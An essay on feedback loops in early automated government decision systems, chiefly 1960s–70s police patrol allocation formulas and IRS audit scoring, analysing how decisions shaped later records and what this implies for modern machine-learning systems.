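# Feedback loops in early automated government decision systems, and what they teach about AI

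## The early systems and the ways decisions alter data

From the 1950s to the 1970s, public agencies in the United States began to use formulas and computers for decisions that officials had until then made by custom or judgment. Police departments used them to place patrol cars, highway departments to plan roads, fire departments to site engine companies, and welfare departments to check benefit cases. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, used them to choose returns for audit. Most of these systems were weighted sums, averages of past counts or simple statistical models. Like many present-day AI systems, they were part of feedback loops, in which the decisions they informed changed the records that officials later used to update the systems or judge whether they worked.

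Police departments adopted computers quickly. *Police and Computer Technology* (Colton, 1977) reports a 1971 survey in which 39 percent of 498 departments used computers, including nearly 70 percent of those in cities of 100,000 people or more. Most used them to keep files and look up licence plates, and only some used them to help decide where to send officers. The Internal Revenue Service went further and used computer scores to choose which tax returns to audit. It audited 3.2 million individual returns in fiscal year 1975, according to *How the Internal Revenue Service Selects and Audits Individual Income Tax Returns* (Lowe, 1976), testimony from Congress's own audit office. Local district offices handled 58 percent of those audits and picked 69 percent of their share by computer score, or roughly 1.3 million returns in one year.

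| System | Date | Output | Decision taken on it | Records that came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police patrol, St. Louis | Formula in 1958, computer trial in 1967 | Each area's share of patrol; later, expected calls by place and time | How many cars to field, and on which beats | Calls, crime reports, arrests, officers' stops |
| Police patrol, Los Angeles | From March 1969, in one division | Expected calls and the cars needed to answer them | How many cars to free for preventive patrol | Calls, dispatch delays, arrests, officers' own observations |
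| Fire companies, New York | Late 1960s and 1970s | Estimated travel times for different placements | Which companies to open, close or move | Alarms, response times, fire reports |
| Highway planning | 1950s and 1960s | Forecast traffic on each planned road | Which roads to build, and how wide | Traffic counts and travel surveys |
| Tax audit selection | Score from about 1969 | A score for each return | Which returns to examine | Findings on the chosen returns, plus separate random audits |
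| Welfare case review | 1970s | Error rates from sampled cases; lists of mismatches between files | Which cases to reopen or close | Reviewers' findings on those cases |

The date for the tax score is the least well supported of these, because it comes from *The IRS Is Watching You*, a short article on the website Statistics.com. The random audits behind the score are better documented. *Resource Requirements and Allocations in IRS' Audit Division* (Hoffman, Joel and Pearl, 1979), a review by the National Bureau of Standards, traces them to returns filed in 1964.

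### Three conditions for a loop

A feedback loop exists when a system's output changes the data that people later use to update or judge it. The output must change decisions, the decisions must change the records, and the records must return to the system. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes the same chain in current machine learning, where a model informs decisions, the decisions alter the world, and the altered world generates new data that alter the model. If any link is missing, there is no loop, though the system may be bad for other reasons.

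In these agencies, the computer's output often did not change decisions. Colton records that by 1975 only one of the nine district commanders in St. Louis still asked for the computer's patrol reports. At the IRS, experienced staff looked through the high-scoring returns and dropped some before any audit began. Lowe noted that past evaluations of the scoring had virtually ignored how this screening affected the selection. A researcher therefore needs the deployment sheets or audit lists, as well as the formula, to show that a loop existed.

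Whether a decision changes the records depends on how events enter them. A discovered incident is recorded because the agency sent an official to look, as when an officer stops a car and finds stolen goods in it. A reported incident is recorded because a member of the public reported it, as when a resident telephones about a burglary. Moving patrol cars around a city can change the number of discovered incidents within days, but it affects telephone calls much less. *Patrol Allocation Methodology for Police Departments* (Chaiken, 1975) states that telephone calls make up most of the calls for service that patrol cars answer. A model that forecasts calls therefore has a weaker feedback loop than a formula that counts arrests, even if both direct the same cars.

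The link in the loop that an agency can most easily cut is the return of records to the system. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, point out that retraining on new cases creates no loop of this kind if those cases enter the data regardless of the decision. The tax agency came close to this by building its scoring formulas from random audits, which checked cases drawn by chance with known probabilities, whatever the system predicted about them. The scores determined most of the returns that district offices audited, but not the cases used to build the next formula.

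Modern accounts of the period tend to skip some of these links. Bunk's *The 1960s Experiment That Created Today's Biased Police Surveillance* calls the outputs of the Police Beat Algorithm self-fulfilling prophecies. Saul Gass, an IBM mathematician, developed the algorithm for a presidential crime commission to divide a city into beats and assign police to them. Bunk's claim is plausible, but supporting it would require data on where police then went, what they recorded there, and whether anyone used those records in a later plan, and the piece offers none.

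### Three routes from decision to data

Decisions can alter data in ways that look alike in a table of counts and call for different repairs.

Selective observation means that an agency records outcomes only, or mostly, where the system directed its attention. A tax office that audits only high-scoring returns misses the errors in the rest.

Outcome change means that acting on a prediction alters the thing predicted. In an example from Pagan and colleagues, a lender who expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

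Recording change means the people who supply or keep the records change what they record because of the system. In Boston, some police districts fielded their planned number of cars at the start of a shift and then sent several to court or other duties, so the availability sheet listed more cars than were on patrol.

The Boston episode, which Colton's volume takes from a 1974 consultants' report, also included a partial remedy. The daily report began to list the withdrawn cars and the time each one left, which worked because someone could check the sheet against another source. In general, correcting for recording change requires an independent measurement of the outcome, one that the deciding agency neither produces nor influences. Correcting for selective observation requires looking where the system did not direct attention, which random audits do. Neither remedy is enough for outcome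 change. An agency could examine every case in the city honestly and still not know what would have happened had it acted differently, because its records cover only what happened after it acted. To find out, it needs to compare places or periods in which the decision differed for reasons unconnected with the prediction.

Nobody knew at the time how strong outcome change was in police work. Chaiken wrote that if a department doubled or halved its patrol cars, no one could say with any certainty what would happen to crime rates or to the share of incidents that ended in a patrol arrest. If arrests in the old records rise after a department added cars, we can't tell from the arrest count alone whether officers saw more of the same crime, the amount of crime changed, or officers wrote up encounters they would once have let pass.

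Present-day research instead classifies loops by the part of the decision process that the decision feeds back into. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five cases: who comes forward to be assessed, what those people are really like, what the agency can observe about them, how their outcomes turn out, and which outcomes enter the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reviews 27 papers and keeps the five types. Selective observation corresponds mostly to the last type, and outcome change covers real changes in people and in their outcomes. Recording change fits less well, because in this classification the people who game the system are those subject to the decision, such as students who cram for an admissions test. In the agencies of the 1960s and 1970s, the officials who filled in the forms also had reasons to game it.

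### Whether an error grows, persists or shrinks

A feedback loop does not always make an error worse. Suppose a city has two districts with equal amounts of crime, and an old mistake has put 60 of its 100 patrol cars in the north and 40 in the south. If the officers in each car discover ten incidents a year, the files will show 600 incidents in the north and 400 in the south.

If the department assigns next year's cars in proportion to discovered incidents, the north gets 60 again every year, and the loop preserves the error. If the department instead moves five cars each year to the district with more recorded incidents, the north has 65 cars the next year and 70 the year after, and the loop amplifies the error. If the department uses the proportional rule but also counts 500 reported incidents from each district, which do not depend on patrols, the totals become 1,100 and 900. The north's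 allotment then falls to 55 cars, and to 52.5 a year later, so the loop damps the error, halving it each year.

All three versions have the same bias in what officers discover. They differ in how the department uses counts to allocate patrol cars, and in how much of the count comes from records that patrols do not affect. Knowing that arrests follow police cars is therefore not enough to tell whether a formula will produce a runaway feedback loop. Damping pulls the allocation towards whatever the unaffected records contain, including any bias in them. If southern residents call the police less often about the same crimes, the allocation will settle with too few cars in the south for the crime there.

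Many police departments assigned officers by a workload formula, a weighted sum of calls, crimes, arrests and similar counts. Such a formula could produce both amplifying and damping feedback. Chaiken observed that arrests and recorded crimes partly depend on how many officers an area already has, so a well-staffed area could seem to need still more. He also observed that a commander who succeeded in cutting crime would receive fewer officers the next time the department ran the formula. This second effect is damping, but it is undesirable because it takes officers away from commanders who used them well. Chaiken inferred both effects by reasoning and did not measure either, so which was stronger in a given city is unknown.

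Engineers call a feedback loop positive if it amplifies a change and negative if it damps one. Because other writers use the same words for good and bad results, Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether a system settles, and whether it settles in a desirable state. Their simulations of a recommendation service produce both desirable and undesirable outcomes. In one, the service initially underestimates one group's interest in an item, and new data on users' behaviour gradually corrects the error. In another, users who receive no recommendation leave, and newcomers tend to join the larger group. One group falls from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 and stays there. The simulations rely on assumptions about how users behave, so they show that these outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

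### Updating a system and judging it

Officials may use records to update a system, by re-estimating its weights or refreshing its forecasts, or to validate it, by checking its predictions against the records. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) counts either use as a feedback loop if the records depend on past predictions, but the two uses have different consequences.

Suppose a formula wrongly ranks a district as the most dangerous in the city. The police send cars there, and officers make arrests. At the end of the year, an analyst compares the ranking with the arrests, finds the district at the top of both, and concludes that the formula works. This can happen even if nobody re-estimates the formula, and repeating the check the next year will not help because the new arrests come from the same deployment. The Los Angeles police judged their patrol model partly by officers' own observations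 and the resulting arrests. Extra time on free patrol could have increased both, whether or not the forecasts were accurate.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study models that look optimal in hindsight on the data their own predictions helped shape. An agency that retrains such a model on that data gets the same model back. This may not be the model with the lowest error once each candidate's effect on the data is taken into account, so an agency could retrain every year, find no better model in its records, and still be using a poor one.

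A feedback loop that affects only the data used to update a system is less dangerous, because a test on data that the system's decisions did not shape can expose it. The tax agency used its random audits both to build and to test its scores. When Hoffman and colleagues compared the scores of randomly audited returns with the tax errors auditors had found, the two rankings agreed less closely than the researchers had expected. They could not have made that comparison across the full range of taxpayers if they had only had returns selected by the scores.

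### Formulas that people worked by hand

Many of these systems would not count as automated today. St. Louis adopted its patrol formula in 1958, years before it installed a computer. Chaiken noted that a clerk could calculate such formulas by hand, though the work was tedious. When a St. Louis police major redesigned one district's patrols in 1966, he and a sergeant spent six weeks on the research and calculations. The computer model that followed in 1967 automated more of the updating. It used exponential smoothing, in which each new forecast is a weighted average of the latest count and the previous forecast.

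The hand-worked formulas are still evidence about the mechanism, because none of the three conditions requires a machine. A loop needs a rule that turns records into decisions and a set of records that the decisions affect, and a clerk with a table of weights can apply the rule as well as a processor can. Paper formulas are also easier to study. They had few terms, with weights that anyone could read, so a researcher can work out how many officers an extra hundred arrests would have brought to a district. Tracing a single record through a large neural network is rarely so easy.

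The old cases cannot show how quickly a feedback loop's effects can grow or how large they can become. Departments revised their plans every few months or years, and commanders ignored the plans when they liked. An amplifying loop that repeats four or five times under those conditions may leave little trace, but that does not mean the effect would be small in a system that retrains every night and acts without review. The cities were also changing for other reasons. Serious crime recorded by the St. Louis police rose by 20.8 percent in 1969, the first year of computer-assisted patrol across the whole city, but there were similarly large increases in the two years before, according to Colton's volume.

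## Tracing which records the decisions produce: police patrol formulas

Someone looking for a feedback loop can start by listing the formula's inputs and asking which ones the agency's own decisions help create. Police patrol formulas suit this exercise because they had few inputs and their weights are still available in print.

### How the formulas worked

O. W. Wilson, an American police chief and teacher of police administration, introduced hazard formulas in the 1930s to divide officers among precincts by a weighted score. The department picks the factors it considers relevant, such as violent crimes and calls for service, and weights each by importance. It then calculates a precinct's share of the city's total for each factor, multiplies each share by the factor's weight, adds the products and divides by the sum of the weights. The result is that precinct's share of the officers.

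Chaiken illustrated the method with an invented city of three precincts. He worked out Precinct C's share under two sets of weights, and the same arithmetic gives the other two precincts' shares.

| | Precinct A | Precinct B | Precinct C | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent outdoor crimes | 280 | 500 | 900 | 1,680 |
| Other serious crimes | 700 | 1,400 | 2,500 | 4,600 |
| Other calls for service | 6,000 | 20,000 | 56,000 | 82,000 |
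| Share of officers, weights 1, 1, 1 | 13.1% | 28.2% | 58.7% | 100% |
| Share of officers, weights 7, 2, 1 | 15.4% | 29.4% | 55.2% | 100% |

Precinct C has the most violent crime, yet it loses officers when the department raises the weight on violent crime. It has 54 percent of the city's violent outdoor crimes but 68 percent of the other calls, so shifting weight from calls to crimes reduces its share of officers. The quietest precinct gains the most. Chaiken thought this could happen in many cities, since high-crime areas often have an even larger share of other calls. He wrote that departments had spent many hours trying to agree on the right weights, but that no right weights existed.

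A workload formula looks similar, but its weights are the hours officers spend on each kind of event, and the department applies them to counts instead of shares. If each crime in the example took one hour and every other call took half an hour, Precinct C would have 31,400 of the city's 47,280 hours of work and would get 66 percent of the officers. Chaiken accepted this method only for equalising workloads, and he did not recommend hazard formulas for any purpose.

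Every hazard formula is equivalent to a workload formula with different weights. The weight on a single event is the factor's hazard weight divided by the factor's total for the city. Under the weights 7, 2 and 1, one violent crime counts as much as about 342 other calls. Rare events can therefore have great influence, which matters for feedback. If a city with 1,000 officers makes only 100 arrests a year for some offence, and its formula gives those arrests a tenth of the total weight, each arrest determines where roughly one officer is assigned.

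### Sorting the inputs

The Los Angeles police used a longer formula in the 1970s, with ten factors whose weights add up to 19. *Patrol Force Allocation For Law Enforcement* (Sohn and Kennedy, 1978), a planning guide for the Justice Department, sets it out in full. The last two columns below are a judgment about how such records ordinarily arise and do not come from the guide.

| Factor | Weight out of 19 | Who usually creates the record | Effect of moving patrol cars |
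|---|---|---|---|
| Selected crimes and attempts | 5 | Mostly victims and witnesses, sometimes officers | Moderate |
| Radio calls handled by patrol cars | 4 | Mostly the public | Small |
| Felony arrests | 3 | Officers | Large |
| Misdemeanour arrests | 1 | Officers | Large |
| Vehicles recovered | 1 | Mostly officers | Large |
| Property loss | 1 | Victims | Small |
| Injury traffic accidents | 1 | The public and officers | Small |
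| Population, street miles, population density | 3 | Census takers and mapmakers | None |

Arrests and recovered vehicles depend most directly on where officers are, and they account for 5 of the 19 points, or 26 percent. Only 3 points come from facts that patrol cannot change in the short run. The other 11 points are mixed and harder to sort.

Recorded crime is the hardest input to classify. Chaiken warned that reported crimes, as well as arrests, can make a well-staffed area seem to need still more officers. Sohn and Kennedy added that crimes may go unreported in areas with too few patrol cars. If so, even records that come from public reports depend partly on where police are deployed.

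Chaiken's other warning, about the commander who reduces crime and then loses officers, concerns the same input, but the effect runs in the opposite direction. More officers can raise the crime count by uncovering offences and lower it by preventing them. Suppose extra patrols prevent 50 burglaries and uncover 50 drug offences, leaving the total number of recorded crimes unchanged. A typical version of Wilson's formula gave 4 points to each crime in the FBI's more serious class, which includes burglary, and 3 to each crime in the less serious one, which includes drug offences. The precinct's score would therefore fall by 50 points and it would lose officers. An analyst who marks an input as "affected by patrol" also needs some idea of which way the effect runs.

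Patrol decisions seem to affect records of calls from the public least, but they still have small effects. Some calls come from officers by radio, so the count depends partly on where officers patrol. If the formula counts hours instead of calls, the hours include travel to the scene, which takes longer when few cars are free. A thinly patrolled precinct then appears to have slightly more work per call, which would bring it more cars, creating a damping loop that is probably weak.

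An event can also enter the score more than once. Chaiken asked how a department that uses calls, crimes and arrests as factors should count the hours spent on a call that turns out to be a serious crime and ends in two arrests. The answer is simple in principle, but he noted that departments might not have data that let them separate the overlaps. Officers' decisions can therefore influence the score more than the printed weight on arrests suggests.

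Los Angeles later dropped arrests from its formula, but the problem remained. The method in use by 1978 was based on calls for service, officer-initiated activity, time unavailable for administrative reasons, and selected crimes. The department added up the hours for the first three, calculated each area's percentage of those hours and of the crimes, and averaged the two. An area with more officers would have produced more officer-initiated hours, and those hours now counted directly towards its next allocation.

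The choice of inputs could change where many officers were assigned. Sohn and Kennedy summarised a comparison by Ferreira, who used New York City data to divide 600 patrol units among 69 districts by five methods. The number of units in a district differed between methods by 10 to 40 percent on average. A formula that gave most of its weight to outdoor crimes left 11 districts with units busy more than 60 percent of the time, while one based on calls alone left none. Ferreira ran each method once, so the comparison shows how much the allocation depended on the formula, but not what would have happened after several years of feedback.

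### When arrests set the next deployment

The split in the previous section's 60/40 example stays the same as long as crime is equal in the north and south, arrests are proportional to officers, and the department assigns officers in proportion to last year's arrests. Letting the two districts differ slightly extends the example.

Now suppose the south has 5 percent more crime, so each officer there makes 5 percent more arrests. To match officers to crime, the department should put 48.8 percent of its officers in the north. The ratio of northern to southern officers starts at 1.5 and is divided by 1.05 each year, so after *t* years it is 1.5 / 1.05^*t*. The north's share falls to the right level after about nine years, then keeps falling until almost every officer is in the south.

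Adding public calls changes this. Suppose residents' calls exactly track the true amount of crime, and the department sets the north's share of officers to a weighted average of the north's shares of arrests and calls. The table shows the percentage of officers sent north when the correct figure is 49%.

| Basis of allocation | Start | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
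| Arrests only | 60 | 59 | 54 | 48 | 36 | 12 |
| Four-fifths arrests, one-fifth calls | 60 | 57 | 49 | 46 | 44 | 44 |
| Half arrests, half calls | 60 | 54 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |

Even a one-fifth weight on calls stops the runaway drift, although the north settles about five percentage points too low. With equal weights, the error falls to about one point.

When crime is equal in both districts, the weight on arrests is the fraction of the error that remains from one year to the next. In the Los Angeles formula, arrests and recovered vehicles had 26 percent of the weight. If patrols had no effect on the other factors and those factors were equal in the two districts, a 60/40 split would narrow to about 53/47 in one year. That assumption is generous, for the reasons given above, so the real correction would probably have been slower.

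The result also depends on the assumption that arrests rise in proportion to officers. If they rose only with the square root, so that doubling the officers raised arrests by 41 percent, the arrests-only rule would settle with 48 percent of officers in the north instead of sending a growing share to one district. If arrests rose more than proportionally, the larger district would gain a growing share even with equal crime. Chaiken cited studies from Los Angeles and Seattle on how faster arrival affected arrests at the scene, but he did not think they supported numerical estimates for other cities. A researcher would therefore have to measure how arrests change with officers in a particular city before using the example to predict what would happen there.

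### Work that officers find for themselves

By the 1970s some departments were replacing the formulas with computer programs that treated patrol cars as servers in a queue and calculated how many a precinct needed to keep callers from waiting too long. The programs also had to allow for the time cars spent on things other than calls, such as meals, repairs, errands for superiors, and stops and arrests that officers initiated themselves. Drawing on studies in New York, Kansas City and Los Angeles, Chaiken put this at 45 to 65 percent of a car's time in typical cases.

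Some users of the Law Enforcement Manpower Resource Allocation System (LEMRAS), an IBM program, entered all patrol work and let the program forecast it from past records, just as it did for calls. In *A Patrol Car Allocation Model*, Chaiken and Dormont (1976) rejected this as a conceptual error, because the amount of work other than calls depends on how many cars are on duty, which is what the department is trying to decide. Twice as many cars take twice as many meal breaks, regardless of last year's records. Officers with more free time also notice more things that seem to require police action.

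Some departments were nevertheless satisfied with their forecasts. Chaiken and Dormont presumed that these departments had not varied the number of cars much, or had been lucky. In a system with a feedback loop, a forecast that ignores the effect of the decision can look accurate for years if the decision stays the same, but it fails when someone relies on it to make a change.

Leaving out the officers' own work also failed. When Los Angeles ran LEMRAS using only data on calls, the program calculated how many cars would keep delayed calls under 5 percent. The department fielded that number, but about 40 percent of calls were delayed because many of the cars were busy with other things.

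Chaiken and Dormont's Patrol Car Allocation Model made the officers' own work a function of the number of cars. Let *N* be the cars on duty, *λ* the number of calls per hour, and 1/*μ* the average hours per call. Each car then spends a fraction *λ*/(*Nμ*) of its time on calls. The model assumed that the fraction of time lost to other work was

*U* = *B*₁ × *λ*/(*Nμ*) + *B*₂

and that a precinct had (1 − *U*)*N* "effective" cars for answering calls. A class at the University of California, Los Angeles, had found this straight-line relationship in the city's data. The constants *B*₁ and *B*₂ differed by precinct. If officers find more to do when calls are few, *B*₁ is negative.

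An invented example shows the difference this makes. A precinct has three half-hour calls per hour, *B*₁ = −0.5 and *B*₂ = 0.6. With five cars, each spends 30 percent of its time on calls and 45 percent on other work, which leaves 2.75 effective cars. With ten cars, each spends 15 percent on calls and 52.5 percent on other work, which leaves 4.75. Other work grows from 2.25 to 5.25 car-hours per hour, although nothing about the neighbourhood has changed. A planner who assumed that other work would stay at 2.25 would expect 7.75 effective cars, three more than there would be.

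The model's constants were also estimated from delays rather than by adding up officers' logs. The method took the share of calls that had waited at different staffing levels and used queueing theory to work out how many effective cars would produce such delays. It worked whether or not officers had recorded their other activities, so changes in recording affected it less, but it still needed delays to be recorded honestly. The constants also absorbed errors from other simplifications in the model, so they did not cleanly measure how officers spent their time.

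The model could choose an allocation to minimise the share of calls delayed, the average wait or the total response time. None of these gave a precinct more cars for making more arrests, which was a sound fix for one part of the feedback loop. But the user had to supply the forecast of calls, so any bias in who telephoned the police remained. By January 1976 police departments in Seattle, Atlanta, Toledo, Minneapolis, Edmonton and the Netherlands were using the model. Its authors had checked the adjustment for other work against real data only in Seattle, and only partly, so there was little evidence of how well the model worked in practice.

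### The Police Beat Algorithm and Kansas City

The Police Beat Algorithm has become the best-known example of a self-fulfilling patrol formula, partly through the work of the media scholar Charlton McIlwain. In his essay *The Code That Launched Computational Policing and Modern Racial Profiling* (New America, 2022), McIlwain argues that President Johnson's crime commission treated crime as a problem caused by poor Black people in cities, especially after the 1965 uprising in Watts, Los Angeles. In his view, an algorithm built on that assumption was bound to single out Black neighbourhoods for police attention. The police would then collect more data there, which would direct them back. McIlwain calls the algorithm a proof of concept, but also writes that Kansas City, Missouri, put it into its ALERT II computer system in 1968 and used it to concentrate officers in the largely Black east of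 the city.

Saul Gass described the algorithm in a 1968 conference paper, *On the division of police districts into patrol beats*. Its task was narrower than McIlwain's account suggests. The department first decides how many cars a district will have, and the algorithm then groups census tracts into that number of beats so that each car has about the same workload. Gass borrowed the method from a program for drawing electoral districts. The algorithm keeps beats compact by minimising the sum, over all tracts, of each tract's workload multiplied by its squared distance from the centre of its beat.

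McIlwain describes a wider system that also dealt with crime patterns and likely suspects, and compared groups of suspects such as white and Black people. Gass listed crime patterns and suspects among the problems computers might help police solve, but the beat algorithm does not cover them. Its equations contain no term for suspects or race.

Whether the algorithm would have created a feedback loop depends on how the user measured workload. Gass printed a set of weights from the International Association of Chiefs of Police that included arrests, so officers' own decisions would have directly affected the score. In his own trials he used serious crimes, population, area, crimes multiplied by population, and crimes multiplied by area. He took the crime figures from the Cleveland police report for 1966. In the one district whose results he gave in detail, the nine existing beats had between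 186 and 571 serious crimes each, and the beats the algorithm drew to equalize crime had between 373 and 478.

Equalising crime in this way puts more patrol per square mile where recorded crime is dense. If closer patrol leads to more recorded crime, the beats there will shrink further the next time someone runs the program. But victims report most burglaries and car thefts, so the effect should be weaker than it would be if the formula used arrests. Gass also kept Cleveland's six police districts as they were, so his trials could redraw beats within a district but not move cars between districts.

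One part of the paper does support McIlwain's concern. Gass planned to continue the work in Alexandria, Virginia, with a keyboard that would let a police planner choose what to include in the workload measure. His examples were murders, street miles and welfare cases. A planner who counted welfare cases would have directed patrols to poor neighbourhoods regardless of how much crime they had. That would be objectionable in itself, but it would create a feedback loop only if patrols changed the number of welfare cases.

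The evidence for the algorithm's use in Kansas City is weak. Gass's paper does not mention the city. The police there did launch ALERT in 1968, according to the department's *KCPD moving to web-based criminal info system that will allow for e-ticketing* (2010). A Kansas City Police Department booklet from the early 1970s presents ALERT II mainly as a shared file of wanted people, stolen cars, warrants and arrests. It lists "resource allocation" and "beat analysis" among the system's research services, which fits McIlwain's claim but also fits many other methods. The campaign that McIlwain cites as the first example, Operation Robbery Control, began in December 1973, according to the Kansas City Police Department's *Annual Report for 1973* (1974). That was five years after the supposed installation and followed an 11.5 percent rise in robberies, which could have prompted a crackdown without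 any algorithm.

A consultant's article, Kalat's *Nervous System*, repeats the claim and adds, without citing a document, that Kansas City used the algorithm to draw the 15 beats in its well-known experiment on preventive patrol. Sohn and Kennedy's description of the experiment suggests otherwise. They write that the researchers used 15 of the city's beats and divided them at random into three groups.

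Kalat also reports that Operation Robbery Control cut robberies by 27 percent compared with the year before. If that figure is right, it is hard to reconcile with a self-fulfilling prediction. Police learn of most robberies from the victims, and after such a drop a formula based on robbery counts would have sent fewer officers to the area the next time, as happened to Chaiken's successful commander. The kind of loop McIlwain describes would have had to run through stops and arrests. Kansas City had records that could have fed such a loop. The Kansas City Police Department's *Dispatch Reporting System* (1973) documents a computer system for dispatch data that covered services officers initiated as well as those the public requested. It is unknown whether anyone used these records to set later patrols.

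A researcher could test part of the claim. The 1973 annual report lists the city's patrol beats as revised in January 1972. With the boundaries of those beats and crime counts by census tract for the years before the revision, the researcher could run Gass's published method and see whether it produces a similar map. A close match would be good evidence that the department used the method, but not that a feedback loop followed.

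## Testing forecasts against outside records: St. Louis, Los Angeles and victim surveys

St. Louis and Los Angeles both compared their computer forecasts with what later happened. They also counted calls from residents separately from events that officers initiated. A researcher can therefore compare the forecasts with residents' calls, which patrols barely affect, and with officer-initiated events, which patrols largely produce.

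### How St. Louis forecast calls

The St. Louis police divided the city into several hundred small map areas of about ten blocks each. Whenever a dispatcher sent a car, a ticket recorded the time, the address, the type of call and how long the car was busy. Each week a program used the tickets to update an exponentially smoothed average for every type of call in every area:

*S*ₜ = *a* × *x*ₜ/*W*ₜ + (1 − *a*) × *S*ₜ₋₁

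Here *x*ₜ is the number of calls in week *t*, *W*ₜ is the usual ratio of that week's calls to an average week's, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the newest week gets. To forecast a particular hour, the program multiplied the average by the coming week's *W* and by that hour's usual share of the week's calls.

The program modeled calls as independent events, which gives the counts a Poisson distribution. The variance of that distribution equals its mean, so the actual count will often differ from even a perfect forecast of the average. If the true average is 100 calls, chance alone will produce fewer than about 80 or more than about 120 one time in 20.

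A queueing table then converted each forecast into a number of cars. Suppose the forecast is six calls in an hour, each taking half an hour. With four cars on duty, 51 percent of callers wait for a free car. The share falls to 24 percent with five cars, 10 percent with six and 4 percent with seven. According to Chaiken and Dormont, the department's policy was to keep the share who waited under 15 percent, which would take six cars in this example.

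### The 1967 trial

The trial ran from 2 January to 9 July 1967. The Ninth District split its patrol force in two. Some cars answered calls on beats drawn from the forecasts, and the others patrolled areas where computer maps showed recent crime. The Seventh District carried on as before. Richard Crowther evaluated the results in *Allocation of Patrol Manpower Resources in the Saint Louis Police Department*, but he had helped design the forecasting model, so the evaluation was not independent.

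For the three weeks from 6 to 26 March, the forecasts for the Ninth District came close to the number of calls that arrived.

| Time of day | Calls predicted | Actual calls |
|---|---|---|
| 7 a.m. to 11 a.m. | 354 | 369 |
| 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. | 482 | 447 |
| 3 p.m. to 7 p.m. | 628 | 608 |
| 7 p.m. to 11 p.m. | 588 | 661 |
| 11 p.m. to 3 a.m. | 424 | 398 |
| 3 a.m. to 7 a.m. | 195 | 141 |
| Total | 2,671 | 2,624 |

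Crowther divided the week into 42 four-hour blocks and fitted a straight line to the predicted and actual figures. The forecasts explained 90 percent of the variation in calls. They explained 73 percent of the variation in workload (the minutes cars spent on calls) and overstated total workload by 7 percent.

These scores are less impressive than they sound, because anyone who knows that Saturday evenings are busy and the hours before dawn are quiet can explain much of the variation between blocks. Crowther did not compare the forecasts with a simpler rule. Another of his tables suggests that the newest records added almost nothing. He forecast the calls for 27 March to 16 April twice, first from records that ended on 21 January and then from records that ended on 25 March. The first forecast was 2,957 calls and the second was 2,960, while the actual number was 2,869. Since nine more weeks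 of data changed the forecast by only three calls, a feedback loop running through those data can't have changed it much either.

The trial did change the call records in one respect. The program counted every dispatch as an incident, so a call that needed two cars counted twice. The Ninth District now used two-officer cars, which seldom needed a second car. Dispatches of assisting cars there fell from 7,143 in the half-year before the trial to 1,961 during it, while in the Seventh District they fell only from 8,232 to 7,838. The time a car spent on a call in the Ninth District also fell by about a quarter. The number of incidents to which dispatchers sent cars fell by only 5 percent, so a planner who used these records to measure residents' demand for police would have greatly overestimated the decline.

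### What officers recorded on their own initiative

If officers discover more incidents when they have more free patrol time, the Ninth District should have recorded more discovered incidents during the trial. Crowther counted five kinds of report in both districts over eight three-week periods before the trial and eight during it.

| | Ninth, before | Ninth, during | Change | Seventh, before | Seventh, during | Change |
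|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult arrests | 3,170 | 2,704 | −15% | 2,980 | 3,125 | +5% |
| Field interrogations | 3,437 | 3,459 | +1% | 3,550 | 2,085 | −41% |
| Insecure buildings | 89 | 21 | −76% | 27 | 38 | +41% |
| Curfew notices | 428 | 485 | +13% | 243 | 133 | −45% |
| Summonses for dangerous driving | 4,178 | 3,238 | −22% | 3,065 | 3,291 | +7% |

The five counts combined fell by 12 percent in each district. They show no sign of a general surge in discovered incidents where the department had changed its methods, though the mix of reports changed a good deal.

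The comparison is too weak to rule one out. The trial's rules discouraged officers in the call cars from starting work of their own, which would have offset any extra activity by the preventive cars. The Ninth District also lost officers as the trial went on. Many arrests follow a resident's call, so the arrest figures mix these with arrests from work that officers started themselves. The Seventh District was not a stable basis for comparison either. When Crowther compared changes in recorded crime in the two districts over four earlier pairs of half-years, 11 of 39 statistical tests showed a significant difference, compared with about two expected by chance.

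The city's monthly figures show more clearly what officer-initiated records measure. In 1966 dispatchers sent cars to 53 percent more incidents in July than in January, and recorded serious crime was 24 percent higher. In 1967 officers made 36 percent fewer radio calls in July than in January to report that they were stopping to do something they had chosen to do. Crowther attributed the drop to officers having less time for anything else when they were busy with calls. A formula based on these officer-initiated records would have identified January as the month that needed the most police.

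In the Ninth, the test district, recorded serious crimes rose by 11 percent and thefts of less than $50 by 30 percent. In the Seventh, they fell by 8 percent and 10 percent respectively. It is unclear from the police figures how much of the rise in thefts reflected fuller reporting or recording. According to Colton, the Governmental Research Institute, a local body that helped evaluate the trial, argued that rising crime made the new methods even more important. If crime had fallen, the department could have credited the new methods, so by that reasoning no crime figure could have counted against them.

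### The Los Angeles error tables

Los Angeles began using LEMRAS, the IBM forecasting package, in its Van Nuys division in 1969. The division's records changed as they would in a feedback loop. Between June 1968 and June 1969, calls from the public fell by 10 percent, while incidents that officers observed rose by 51 percent. Felony arrests from those observations more than doubled, and felony arrests from radio calls fell by 5 percent. The department's planners credited LEMRAS with freeing cars for patrol. But they had not checked how closely Van Nuys followed the program's recommendations, and Colton raises the possibility that commanders had instead pressed their officers for more arrests.

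By 1973 the package covered all five divisions in the San Fernando Valley, and the department published its forecast errors for three successive four-week periods between late March and June. In the first, deployment period 4, the forecasts fell 9 percent short for public calls alone and 26 percent short when planners included officer-initiated events. Subtracting the figures for public calls from the combined figures gives the error on officer-initiated events alone. The table leaves out Van Nuys because a faulty printout lost the division's Sunday totals in period 6.

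| Four Valley divisions, 1973 | Public calls, predicted | Public calls, actual | Error | Officer-initiated, predicted | Officer-initiated, actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 4 | 14,123 | 15,446 | −9% | 3,773 | 8,637 | −56% |
| Period 5 | 16,424 | 16,112 | +2% | 9,105 | 11,435 | −20% |
| Period 6 | 16,986 | 16,570 | +3% | 11,231 | 11,024 | +2% |

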